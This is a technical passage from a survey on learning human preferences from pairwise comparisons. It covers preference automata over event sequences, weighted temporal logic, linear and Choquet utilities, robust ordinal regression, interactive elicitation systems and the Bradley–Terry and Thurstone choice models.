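A few rules may be too simple to describe a whole network but good enough to explain a single prediction. To find such rules, Fossemò and colleagues made small random changes to the two recipes in a pair, recorded the network's prediction for each altered pair, and used ILASP to learn rules from these predictions. With 105 altered pairs and moderate changes, the rules matched the network's predictions on 86% of the original pairs using 15 selected attributes, and on 94% using 34.

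Smaller changes raised agreement to 98%, but high agreement is easier to reach when the altered recipes are nearly the same, because the network gives almost all of them the same answer and one rule is enough to reproduce it. The rules learned from smaller changes also matched people's stated tastes less well. For 5–10% of predictions, mostly where the network was uncertain about nearly all the altered pairs, ILASP returned no rules, and the averages exclude these cases.

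Each explanation also needs its own search. With 190 altered pairs, 15 selected attributes and moderate changes, a search took about 400 seconds, so explaining 105 predictions would take almost 12 hours. A single rule set for the whole network covers every prediction and took less than two hours to learn with the same number of pairs, but it agreed with the network only 66% of the time.

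## Learning preferences over sequences of events

Most of the options so far have been single things, such as cars or recipes, that a fixed list of attributes can describe. A robot's path is a series of events, and a person may care about their order and timing. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

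1. The bee pollinates tulips first and then at least one other type of flower.
2. It pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
3. It pollinates only tulips.
4. It pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

The first outcome is the best and the fourth is the worst, while the second and third are incomparable. "Tulips, then daisies" is therefore better than "daisies, then tulips", even though the bee visits the same flowers. The rules for journeys in the previous section would not capture this, because they add up the penalties for each leg regardless of order. An analyst could add the attribute "tulips came first", but only after working out that this matters. Listing all the options is also impractical, since three types of flower allow 88,572 sequences of one to ten visits.

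### Temporal logic and finite automata

Temporal logic is a language for statements about time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "always" (at every moment), "eventually" (at some moment) and "until". For example, "no daisies or orchids until tulips" means the bee reaches the tulips before any other flower.

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one event at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and its next state depends only on its current state and the event it reads. To check whether tulips came first, an automaton needs three states: no flower yet, tulips came first, and another flower came first. In an ordinary automaton some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of them. One can translate many temporal logic formulas into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

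### Automata with ranked states

A preference automaton gives each state a rank instead of marking it as accepting or not, and the ranks form a partial order. To compare two sequences, we run the automaton on each and compare the ranks of the final states. The sequences are equally good if the ranks are the same, and incomparable if the ranks differ but neither is above the other. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) used such automata to plan for users who had already stated their goals. Rahmani and Fu learn both the goals and their ranks from comparisons.

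Their worked example has two events, a and b. Four states record whether each event has happened an even or an odd number of times:

| State | Number of a's | Number of b's | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | even | blue |
| 2 | odd | even | orange |
| 3 | even | odd | orange |
| 4 | odd | odd | green |

Blue and green are both better than orange, but incomparable with each other. The sequence bb ends in state 1 (blue), ba ends in state 4 (green), and a ends in state 2 (orange). So bb and ba are both better than a, but incomparable with each other. States 2 and 3 have the same rank, but the automaton needs both because adding an a leads to a different color from each. The sequence a becomes aa, which is blue, while b, which ends in state 3, becomes ba, which is green.

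### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Many automata can fit the same comparisons, and the one with the fewest states is the simplest explanation. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one can quickly check a proposed automaton by running it on both sequences in each comparison.

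For the hardness proof, they start from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a list of good sequences and a list of bad ones, is there an ordinary automaton with at most k states that accepts all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones? They turn the two lists into comparisons:

- Any two good sequences are equally good.
- Any two bad sequences are equally good.
- Every good sequence is better than every bad one.

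If an ordinary automaton separates the lists, ranking its accepting states above the others gives a preference automaton that fits. Conversely, any preference automaton that fits must give all the good sequences one rank and all the bad sequences a lower one. Marking the states with the higher rank as accepting gives an ordinary automaton that separates the lists and has the same number of states.

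Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) show in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* that learning a deterministic finite-state machine is NP-complete even when all the examples are prefixes of one sequence. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding even a nearly smallest machine.

Exact methods for ordinary automata usually start with a prefix tree, which has one node for every beginning of every example. A SAT solver then looks for a way to assign the nodes to n states, and the user raises n until it finds one. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, speed this up by first merging nodes that have identical continuations. In one case this shrank a tree of 20.7 million nodes to 2,533. They tested the tool on 100 random problems of each size, with two possible events,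 50 examples per state and a limit of 20 minutes:

| States in the hidden automaton | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 4–12 | 100% |
| 13 | 99% |
| 14 | 76% |
| 15 | 37% |
| 16 | 4% |

Two older tools solved at most 6% of the problems with 15 states.

### Learning by merging states

Rahmani and Fu avoid this search with a polynomial-time algorithm. It first gives sequences the same rank if the person called them equally good, directly or through a chain of other sequences. It then uses the remaining answers to order the ranks, and builds a prefix tree in which a node has a rank only if its sequence appears in a comparison.

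The algorithm goes through the nodes from the shortest to the longest and tries to merge each one with an earlier state. One merge can force others. If two merged states each have a next state for event a, those next states must merge as well, because each state of the automaton can have only one next state per event. If any of these merges would join states with different ranks, the algorithm undoes the original merge and all the merges it forced.

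In the two-letter example, the comparisons produce a tree with 15 nodes. The main steps are:

1. Merging a with the start fails, because a (orange) and aa (blue) would then have to merge.
2. Merging b with the start fails because of a (orange) and ba (green). Merging b with a fails because of aa (blue) and ba (green).
3. Merging aa with the start works. It also merges aab with b, and aabb with bb.
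4. Merging ab with any earlier state fails, so ab becomes the fourth state.
5. Merging ba with ab works, and every remaining node merges with one of the four states.

The four groups are now {start, aa, bb, aabb}, {a, abb}, {b, aab, aba, baa, bbb} and {ab, ba, abaa, abbb}. These match the four states in the table above.

On arbitrary data, the result may not be the smallest automaton. Meng, An and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* that the most common merging algorithm for ordinary automata stops at a local optimum, where no further merge is possible but a different series of merges might have produced a smaller one.

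### The comparisons that guarantee success

Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm recovers the smallest automaton with the person's true preferences if the data are a "characteristic sample". This requires that:

- the sequences and their beginnings cover every transition of the true automaton;
- for any two of its states, there is some continuation after which the comparisons show that the outcomes are not equally good;
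- at least one compared sequence ends in each state;
- whenever two of the sequences are equally good or one is better, the comparisons say so directly or imply it by transitivity.

A user can't check these conditions without knowing the true automaton. The researchers could check them in their experiments because they had generated the comparisons from the bee's automaton. They drew random sequences of flowers and compared each one with a third or a half of the others, using ten samples of each size:

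| Sequences | Characteristic (a third) | Correct automaton (a third) | Characteristic (a half) | Correct automaton (a half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm found the right automaton for every characteristic sample and for a few other samples. Computing took 40 seconds or less on average, but the number of questions was a problem. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons, even though the automaton only has to track which flower came first and whether another type followed.

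The simulated supervisor also never made a mistake. Because the algorithm follows chains of "equally good" answers, one wrong answer can permanently merge two ranks. Rahmani and Fu plan to let the learner choose its own questions, which should reduce the number it needs to ask.

### A fixed formula with learned weights

If an expert supplies the structure, the comparisons only need to determine numerical values. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, start from a formula that defines acceptable behaviour and learn how much weight to give each part.

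They use signal temporal logic, which applies to measurements over time, such as a car's speed. It gives each behaviour a score called robustness, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if the behaviour violates it. For a single condition, the score is the margin by which the condition is met or missed, so a car travelling at 45 when the limit is 50 scores 5. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

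In one of the paper's examples, the formula requires a measurement to be between 0 and 5 at some time from 3 to 5:

| Time | Measurement | Margin above 0 | Margin below 5 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The score is 2, the largest number in the last column. The weighted version multiplies each value by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. If time 4 has a weight of 3 and all other weights are 1, the score becomes 3 and time 4 determines it.

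Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so no choice of weights can make a violating behaviour count as satisfying or rank it above a satisfying behaviour. Neural reward models also learn to score whole trajectories, but without this guarantee.

### From products of weights to a linear program

The best weights are those that order the most comparisons correctly. Let $w_3$, $w_4$ and $w_5$ be the weights of the three times, and u and v the weights of the two conditions. The score in the example is

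$$\max\big(w_3\min(-u,\,6v),\;\; w_4\min(4u,\,v),\;\; w_5\min(2u,\,3v)\big).$$

The first term is negative for any positive weights and the other two are positive, so the first can never be the largest and the method deletes it. This step, which Karagulle and colleagues call structural pruning, removes every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score.

The remaining terms still multiply unknown weights by each other, as in $w_4 \times 4u$, and integer programming solvers work best with sums. Since everything left is positive, the method can take logarithms, which turn products into sums. With capital letters for the logarithms of the weights, the logarithm of the score is

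$$\max\big(W_4+\min(U+\log 4,\,V),\;\; W_5+\min(U+\log 2,\,V+\log 3)\big).$$

Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so it doesn't change which term a minimum or maximum selects or which behaviour scores higher. For a behaviour that violates the formula, all the values left after pruning are negative, so the method uses their absolute values and swaps the minimum and maximum.

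The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Some yes-or-no variables select the smallest or largest term at each step, and others record which comparisons the model predicts correctly. The solver maximises the number of correct predictions, and taking exponentials at the end recovers the weights. Like the exact methods for rankings, this method tolerates contradictory answers and gives a provably best result if the solver finishes.

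### Tests on a robot and on Formula 1

In the first experiment by Karagulle and colleagues, a robot had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third within the next ten, without entering a forbidden square. The researchers generated ten paths with random weights and paired them into five comparisons. They then learned weights from the original answers, from the same answers with one reversed, and from all five reversed. Each set of weights produced a different path, so changing one answer can change what the robot does. However, five pairs are too few to measure how well the method predicts preferences.

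The second experiment used results from the Formula 1 race at Monza. The formula had five parts, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 served for training and the 2025 race for testing. As a baseline, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights, kept the best one, and averaged the results of 1,000 such runs. They also started the solver from the best of 10,000 random sets and stopped it after four hours, so the weights it returned may not be optimal. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars in the right order:

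| Formula | Cars | Training: random | Training: solver | Test: random | Test: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | finishers only | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| All five parts | all cars | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| Without lap times | finishers only | 86.7% | 93.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Without lap times | all cars | 81.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 64.7% |

The solver always fitted the training races better, but among finishers it did no better on the 2025 race. In the last row, its accuracy fell from 90.2% in training to 64.7% on the test race, well below the random baseline. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a better formula. The gain in the second row could be luck, because there was only one test race and the random baseline in that row had a standard deviation of more than ten points.

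Dropping lap times improved the fit in training, which is odd. The smallest part determines the score, so a large weight on lap times would almost remove their effect from the full formula. Perhaps the solver was still far from the best weights after four hours, though the penalty on large weights may also have contributed.

The race results also don't record human preferences. They rank cars by finishing order, which depends mostly on total time. The experiment tests whether the method can fit a ranking of real sequences, but human preferences may be less regular.

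### Human choices between simulated drives

An earlier study did use human choices. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, showed eight people fifty pairs of simulated drives towards a stop sign and fifty towards a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers picked the best of 1,000 random sets of weights for each person, using 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing:

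| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The formula was slightly more accurate in both cases, but the larger difference was in safety. Using one participant's answers, the researchers tested the models on 100 pairs in which one drive obeyed the stop-sign rule and the other broke it. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the lawful drive higher in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, while the formula did so in all of them, as it is guaranteed to do. After training on fifty more pairs of this kind, the Bradley–Terry model reached 87% and the support vector machine 100%, but neither is guaranteed to rank the lawful drive higher in new pairs.

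The participants' task was also more realistic than in the bee experiment, although the researchers found that comparing even fifty pairs could be overwhelming.

### The price of the guarantee

Someone with expertise in temporal logic has to write the formula. The guarantee covers only what the formula includes, so it doesn't protect cyclists if the formula leaves them out. The method also overrides some real preferences. If a driver prefers to roll slowly past a stop sign, no weights can fit that choice, and it always counts as a violation in the data.

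Even a simple rule can be tricky to write as a formula. A stop sign requires a speed of exactly zero, which leaves no margin, so all lawful stops score zero and the weights can't distinguish between them. In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues had to replace this condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity when it hasn't. The 2025 paper suggests that language models could eventually translate ordinary descriptions into formulas.

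Two formulas with the same meaning can also differ in the preferences they can represent. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with two conditions joined by "and", and four behaviours that satisfy both:

| Behaviour | Margin on condition 1 | Margin on condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
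| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

The weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings. The paper lists seven, but two are impossible and one possible ranking is missing. For example, no weights put behaviours 1 and 4 above 2 and 3, so the formula can't represent someone who likes extremes. Writing the formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible without changing which behaviours are acceptable. Joining the two copies by "and" doesn't help.

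The same paper gives a test that can confirm that a formula allows every ranking of a given set of behaviours. The robot formula failed this test on twelve similar paths, but that doesn't prove that some ranking of them is impossible. Settling that would require checking all 479,001,600 rankings. The formula does allow every ranking of some sets of at least 45 signals, though a robot might not be able to follow those signals.

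## Learning weights for attributes and their interactions

The simplest model that lets attributes trade off against each other gives each one a weight and adds up the results. An option x then has the score

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute i and $w_i$ is its weight. Economists call this a linear utility. ILASP's rules also add up on a single priority level, but they choose from a short list of permitted penalties, while these weights can be any real numbers.

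### From a comparison to an inequality

Suppose that a tenant judges flats by floor area, in units of 10 m², and by the commuting time they save her, in units of 10 minutes. She makes two choices:

- She prefers a flat with 20 m² more space to one that saves her 10 minutes.
- She prefers a flat that saves her 10 minutes to one with 10 m² more space.

Whatever the two flats have in common cancels out, so the first choice means $2w_1 > w_2$ and the second means $w_2 > w_1$. Saving ten minutes is therefore worth more to her than 10 m² and less than 20 m². Weights of 2 and 3 fit, and so do 20 and 30, because multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison.

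In general, let Δ be the list of attribute differences, preferred option minus rejected option. The comparison then requires the weighted sum w·Δ to be positive. Linear programming doesn't allow strict inequalities, but since the weights can always be scaled up, it is enough to require w·Δ ≥ 1. A linear program can then be solved in polynomial time to find weights that fit all the answers or prove that there are none.

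### Weights that violate the fewest comparisons

Now suppose the tenant also prefers a flat that saves 10 minutes to one with 30 m² more space. This requires $w_2 > 3w_1$. Her first two choices make $w_1$ positive, and $w_2$ can't be both less than $2w_1$ and more than $3w_1$, so no weights satisfy all her comparisons.

Finding the weights that violate the fewest comparisons is NP-hard, because minimum-violation ranking is a special case. In that case, each option has its own attribute, which is 1 for that option and 0 for all others. The attribute's weight is then the option's score, so choosing the weights means choosing a ranking.

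Computer scientists call this the densest hemisphere problem. Each comparison becomes a point on a sphere, in the direction of its Δ, and the best weights point to the middle of the hemisphere that contains the most points. Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of attributes.

With two attributes, the exact method is simple. Only the direction of the weights matters, so we can represent every choice of weights as a point on a circle. Each comparison is satisfied on one half of the circle, so m comparisons divide it into at most 2m arcs, and we count the comparisons violated on each arc. More attributes mean far more regions to check. A thousand comparisons create at most 2,000 arcs for two attributes, but up to 999,002 regions for three, about 83 billion for five and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten.

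### Replacing the count with a convex loss

Fitting becomes much easier if we measure how badly the weights miss each comparison instead of counting the misses. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, use a linear program that gives each comparison c a slack $\xi_c$, the amount by which it falls short of the required 1:

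$$\min \sum_c \xi_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Delta_c + \xi_c \ge 1,\quad \xi_c \ge 0.$$

A comparison needs no slack if the weights get it right by a margin of at least 1, slack of 1 if they produce a tie, and more than 1 if they violate it. The total slack is therefore never smaller than the number of violations, and its minimum is zero if some weights fit all the answers.

The smallest slack for a comparison is max(0, 1 − w·Δ), called the hinge loss. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−w·Δ)), is a smooth alternative that the next section derives from a probability model. Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value. The number of violations stays constant over whole regions of weights and then jumps,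 so it has no slope for such a method to follow.

The convex solution can violate more comparisons than necessary. Suppose that another tenant compares three pairs of flats that differ only in size. Twice he picks the flat that is 10 m² larger, and once he picks one that is 50 m² smaller. There is one weight to learn:

| Weight per 10 m² | Violations | Total slack | Total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
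| 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 5.63 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.51 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.91 |
| −1 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.63 |

Any positive weight on size violates only one comparison. But total slack is lowest at a weight of −0.2, and the logistic loss at about −0.25, so both convex methods imply that he prefers smaller flats. The third choice outweighs the other two because its difference in size is five times as large.

Giving that choice more weight makes sense if people waver mostly when the options are close. But if the tenant clicked the wrong button, that one mistake has reversed the model.

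### Ranking support vector machines

When many weights fit equally well, a ranking support vector machine prefers small ones. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2 + C\sum_c \xi_c$$

under the same constraints, where C sets how much a miss costs compared with large weights. If the answers are consistent and C is large, this gives the weights that separate preferred from rejected options by the widest margin.

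Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, replace the squared weights with their absolute values and square the slacks. Squaring a tiny weight leaves almost no penalty on it, so the usual version keeps many tiny weights. With absolute values, the penalty per unit of weight is the same however small the weight is, so attributes that barely improve the fit get a weight of exactly zero. Campigotto and colleagues want this because they expect people to base their decisions on only a few attributes.

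### Interactions and the Choquet integral

A weighted sum can't represent a preference for balanced options. Suppose three flats have scores between 0 and 1 for space and for commute: P has 0.9 and 0.4, Q has 0.4 and 0.9, and R has 0.6 and 0.6. Someone may well like R best. But if both weights are positive, the weighted scores of P and Q add up to 1.3 times the sum of the weights, while twice R's score is only 1.2 times that sum, so at least one of P and Q must score higher than R.

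The Choquet integral solves this by giving a value v(S) to every set S of attributes, instead of only to single ones. The empty set has value 0, the full set has value 1, and adding an attribute to a set never lowers its value. To score an option, sort its attribute values from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and set $x_{(0)} = 0$. The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(x_{(i)} - x_{(i-1)}\big)\, v(S_i),$$

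where $S_i$ contains the attributes whose value is at least $x_{(i)}$.

Let space alone and commute alone each have the value 0.3. Flat P scores at least 0.4 on both attributes, which contributes 0.4 × 1, and its additional 0.5 on space contributes 0.5 × 0.3, for a total of 0.55. Q also scores 0.55, and R ranks highest with 0.6.

For any option, the score is still a weighted sum of the unknown values v(S), so each comparison is a linear inequality, and the linear program and the convex losses work as before. According to *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019), earlier researchers had already built the Choquet integral into an extension of logistic regression.

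The difficulty is the number of unknowns. A general Choquet integral over n attributes has 2ⁿ − 2 free values and n2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints of the form "adding this attribute to this set doesn't lower its value". If only pairs of attributes can interact, there are n(n + 1)/2 − 1 free values, close to n²/2:

| Attributes | Free values, no interactions | Free values, pairs only | Free values, general | Constraints, general |
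|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 19 | 209 | 1,048,574 | 10,485,760 |

### Finding a few interactions

A model limited to pairs of attributes cannot represent larger interactions, even when a single one would explain all the preferences. Gilbert and colleagues instead look for a small number of interactions of any size. Their attributes are yes-or-no, such as whether a cup of frozen yogurt contains a given flavour, and they assign a value to each flavour and to some combinations. Adding a flavour can make the cup worse, which the Choquet integral does not allow.

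In one of their examples, four elements have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and having the first three together subtracts 10 points. If the elements are flavours, the best cup contains the last three and scores 9, while a cup with all four scores 0, the same as an empty one. This model has five parameters, whereas a model with one for every combination of up to three flavours would have 14.

Gilbert and colleagues can find in polynomial time the smallest k for which interactions among at most k attributes fit all the answers. They use a support vector machine with the kernel trick, which avoids listing all the combinations of attributes. Instead, a formula gives the number of combinations that any two options share. Two yogurts that share five flavours, for instance, share 5 + 10 = 15 combinations of one or two flavours.

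Finding the fewest terms that explain a person's answers is NP-hard, even when no answers conflict. Suppose that someone prefers each of several yogurts to an empty cup. For each yogurt, the model needs at least one term that applies to it, and terms for single flavours are enough. The smallest model therefore uses the smallest set of flavours that includes at least one from every yogurt. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Gilbert and colleagues find the smallest model with integer programming.

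Campigotto and colleagues use a convex alternative based on the absolute values of the weights. It sets most weights to zero but doesn't guarantee the fewest terms. It also can't use the kernel trick, so the program has to list every combination it might use. With 20 basic conditions, there are 1,350 combinations of up to three.

### Robust ordinal regression

Different weights that fit the same answers can lead to opposite predictions. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a person who ranks four single items from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Items 1 and 4 together are worth more than items 2 and 3 together under the first set of values (6 against 5), but less under the second (6 against 7).

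Like Wilson and George's method for priority lists, robust ordinal regression predicts a preference only if it holds under every model that fits the comparisons. A linear program tests whether A must beat B by finding the weights that minimize A's lead over B while still fitting the comparisons. If that lead is positive, A beats B under every model that fits.

Given the first tenant's original two choices, saving 10 minutes is worth between 10 and 20 m² to her, so she must prefer 30 m² of extra space to saving 10 minutes. But the method makes no prediction about whether she prefers 30 m² of extra space to saving 20 minutes, because saving 20 minutes is worth between 20 and 40 m² to her.

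If every possible interaction were allowed, we could infer almost nothing from the answers. Gilbert and colleagues therefore consider only the simplest models that fit. They first make the largest interaction as small as possible, then minimise the number of terms.

They tested this on film ratings by 50 IMDb users, with eight genres as attributes. The ratings gave between 10 and 45 training comparisons per user, although the paper describes the sample sizes inconsistently. Precision here counts any prediction about two films with equal ratings as wrong, and recall covers only pairs with unequal ratings.

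| Method | Pairs predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ordinal regression | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

Most of the robust method's large lead in precision comes from pairs with equal ratings. The support vector machine made a prediction for every pair, so its precision and recall together imply that about 40% of the pairs were tied. Among the pairs with a preference, it was right more often than the robust method. Robust ordinal regression is therefore useful mainly when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

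The method also relies on accurate answers. Interactions can represent any ranking, so a mistaken answer rarely makes the data impossible to fit, and the method adds a spurious interaction to explain the mistake. Gilbert and colleagues leave better handling of errors to future work.

### Letting a solver choose the next pair

An interactive system can choose comparisons as it learns, rather than being given them in advance, even when there are too many options to list. A solver finds the option with the highest score under the current weights and a second option that also scores well but differs from the first. The person picks one, the system updates the weights, and the cycle repeats. Most such systems use linear utilities because many solvers can't optimise more complicated functions.

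CLEO, a system by Campigotto and colleagues, assigns weights to logical conditions, so it can include interactions between attributes. For example, a house buyer might want a garden only if there is no park nearby. CLEO's solver extends MaxSAT to conditions with numbers, such as a distance below two kilometres. The buyer chooses between two options, and the second must satisfy at least one condition that the first fails. Attributes that the current model does not use get random values in both options, so the buyer's choice can reveal that one of them matters.

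Waiting for the solver can make such a system unusable. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, measured the wait for the Choice Perceptron, an earlier method that calls a solver twice for each question. They used two tasks, configuring a PC and planning a route. In the routing task, a planner chooses which cities to visit and in what order, weighing distance, duration, fuel, the driver's familiarity with the roads and penalties for skipped cities. With 20 cities, finding one pair of routes took 52 seconds on average, and with 100 cities the solver timed out after 300 seconds.

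Their own method generates 10,000 random options beforehand and chooses each pair from this pool. Choosing a pair took at most 0.05 seconds. Some of the options break a constraint, but comparing them is still meaningful. The method trains 25 sets of weights and looks for options that have a high average score or on which the 25 sets disagree. For routes, it also takes the two options from different clusters. Without this step, the two options in 98% of pairs were so similar that they came from the same cluster, and the final routes were much worse.

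Defresne and colleagues also compared ways of updating the weights. All of them add a multiple of Δ:

- The preference perceptron, which the Choice Perceptron uses, adds the same multiple after every answer.
- The structured perceptron adds it only if the current weights predicted the wrong choice.
- The logistic update, which follows the slope of the logistic loss, multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. If the two scores differ by 3, the factor is 0.05 after a correct prediction and 0.95 after a wrong one.

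Each of 20 simulated users answered 100 questions. Regret is how far the final recommendation falls short of the best option, as a percentage of the best option's score under the user's true weights. The "questions" columns show how many answers it took to bring average regret below 10%:

| Source of pairs | Update | PC: regret | PC: questions | Route: regret | Route: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
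| Solver | preference perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 2.7% | 66 |
| Solver | logistic, retrained on all answers | 8.6% | 47 | 1.4% | 25 |
| Pool | preference perceptron | 7.7% | 67 | 1.1% | 29 |
| Pool | structured perceptron | 8.9% | 69 | 1.2% | 22 |
| Pool | logistic, one answer at a time | 4.9% | 70 | 0.6% | 24 |
| Pool | logistic, retrained on all answers | 2.2% | 50 | 0.5% | 20 |

On the route task, with 10 cities per route, the pool and the logistic update each helped separately. On the PC task, neither the pool nor retraining with the logistic loss reduced regret alone, but together they cut it by two thirds, though they saved hardly any questions.

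The simulation also favoured the logistic update because its users had linear utilities and made errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the logistic loss. Real people's utilities may not be linear, and their errors may not follow that model.

### Thirty people and their Sudoku explanations

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of system on people. The options were explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a certain number. One explanation in the paper uses eight filled cells and one rule about a block, while another uses four filled cells and three rules. The second is shorter, but the researchers consider the first easier to follow. The system learns a weight for each type of cell and rule, and a solver then finds the explanation with the lowest total weight.

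The Choice Perceptron often offered a second explanation that was no better than the first in any respect, so the person's answer was obvious and revealed little about their preferences. The MACHOP method requires the second explanation to be better on at least one attribute. It also favours pairs that differ on attributes that seem important or that earlier pairs have seldom tested. It divides each attribute by the larger of its two values in the current pair so that attributes with large values don't dominate the updates.

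In simulations with 100 questions, average regret fell from 2.0 to 0.4 on Sudoku and from 3.8 to 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles. A regret of 1 means that an explanation's objective value, where lower is better, is twice that of the best explanation.

Thirty people then trained both methods with up to 50 comparisons each. After 10, 30 and 50 comparisons, the researchers used the learned weights to explain the 56 steps of a new Sudoku. For each step, participants chose between the learned explanation and the smallest one, which uses the fewest cells and rules. The remaining answers were "no preference":

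| Comparisons | Preferred MACHOP | Preferred smallest | Preferred Choice Perceptron | Preferred smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After ten comparisons, both methods were worse than showing the smallest explanation. By 30, MACHOP had done most of its learning, while the Choice Perceptron got worse between 30 and 50, which Foschini and colleagues attribute to overfitting. People liked MACHOP's explanations better than the smallest ones, but the figures don't show how close MACHOP's came to the best possible explanations, because nobody knows the participants' true weights.

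MACHOP took 1.4 to 3 seconds on average to find each pair for the participants, compared with 36 seconds for simulated Sudoku users. Some of the simulated users had random weights that favoured complicated explanations, which take the solver longer to find. Each participant still needed 45 to 90 minutes and about 400 choices to complete the full session, including the evaluation.

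## Fitting one score per option with a probability model

The logistic loss in the previous section comes from a probability model of choice. In the model, every option has a fixed score, but the person perceives each score with a random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. She therefore sometimes picks the option with the lower score.

### From noisy scores to choice probabilities

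Let options A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, and let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be independent errors with the same distribution. The person chooses A if $s_A + \varepsilon_A > s_B + \varepsilon_B$. Rearranging this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < s_A - s_B) = F(s_A - s_B),$$

where F(d) is the probability that the difference between two errors is less than d.

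The Thurstone model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927, assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. If each error has variance 1/2, their difference has variance 1, so F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below t is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If A's perceived value is t, A wins when B's perceived value is below t, which has probability $\exp(-e^{s_B-t})$. Averaging over all the values A might have gives

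$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_A-t}\exp(-e^{s_A-t})\,\exp(-e^{s_B-t})\,dt = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Substituting $z = e^{-t}$ turns the integrand into a simple exponential. The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) explains that Gumbel errors also give a simple formula for choices among more than two options. The probability of choosing A from A, B, C and D is $e^{s_A}$ divided by $e^{s_A} + e^{s_B} + e^{s_C} + e^{s_D}$.

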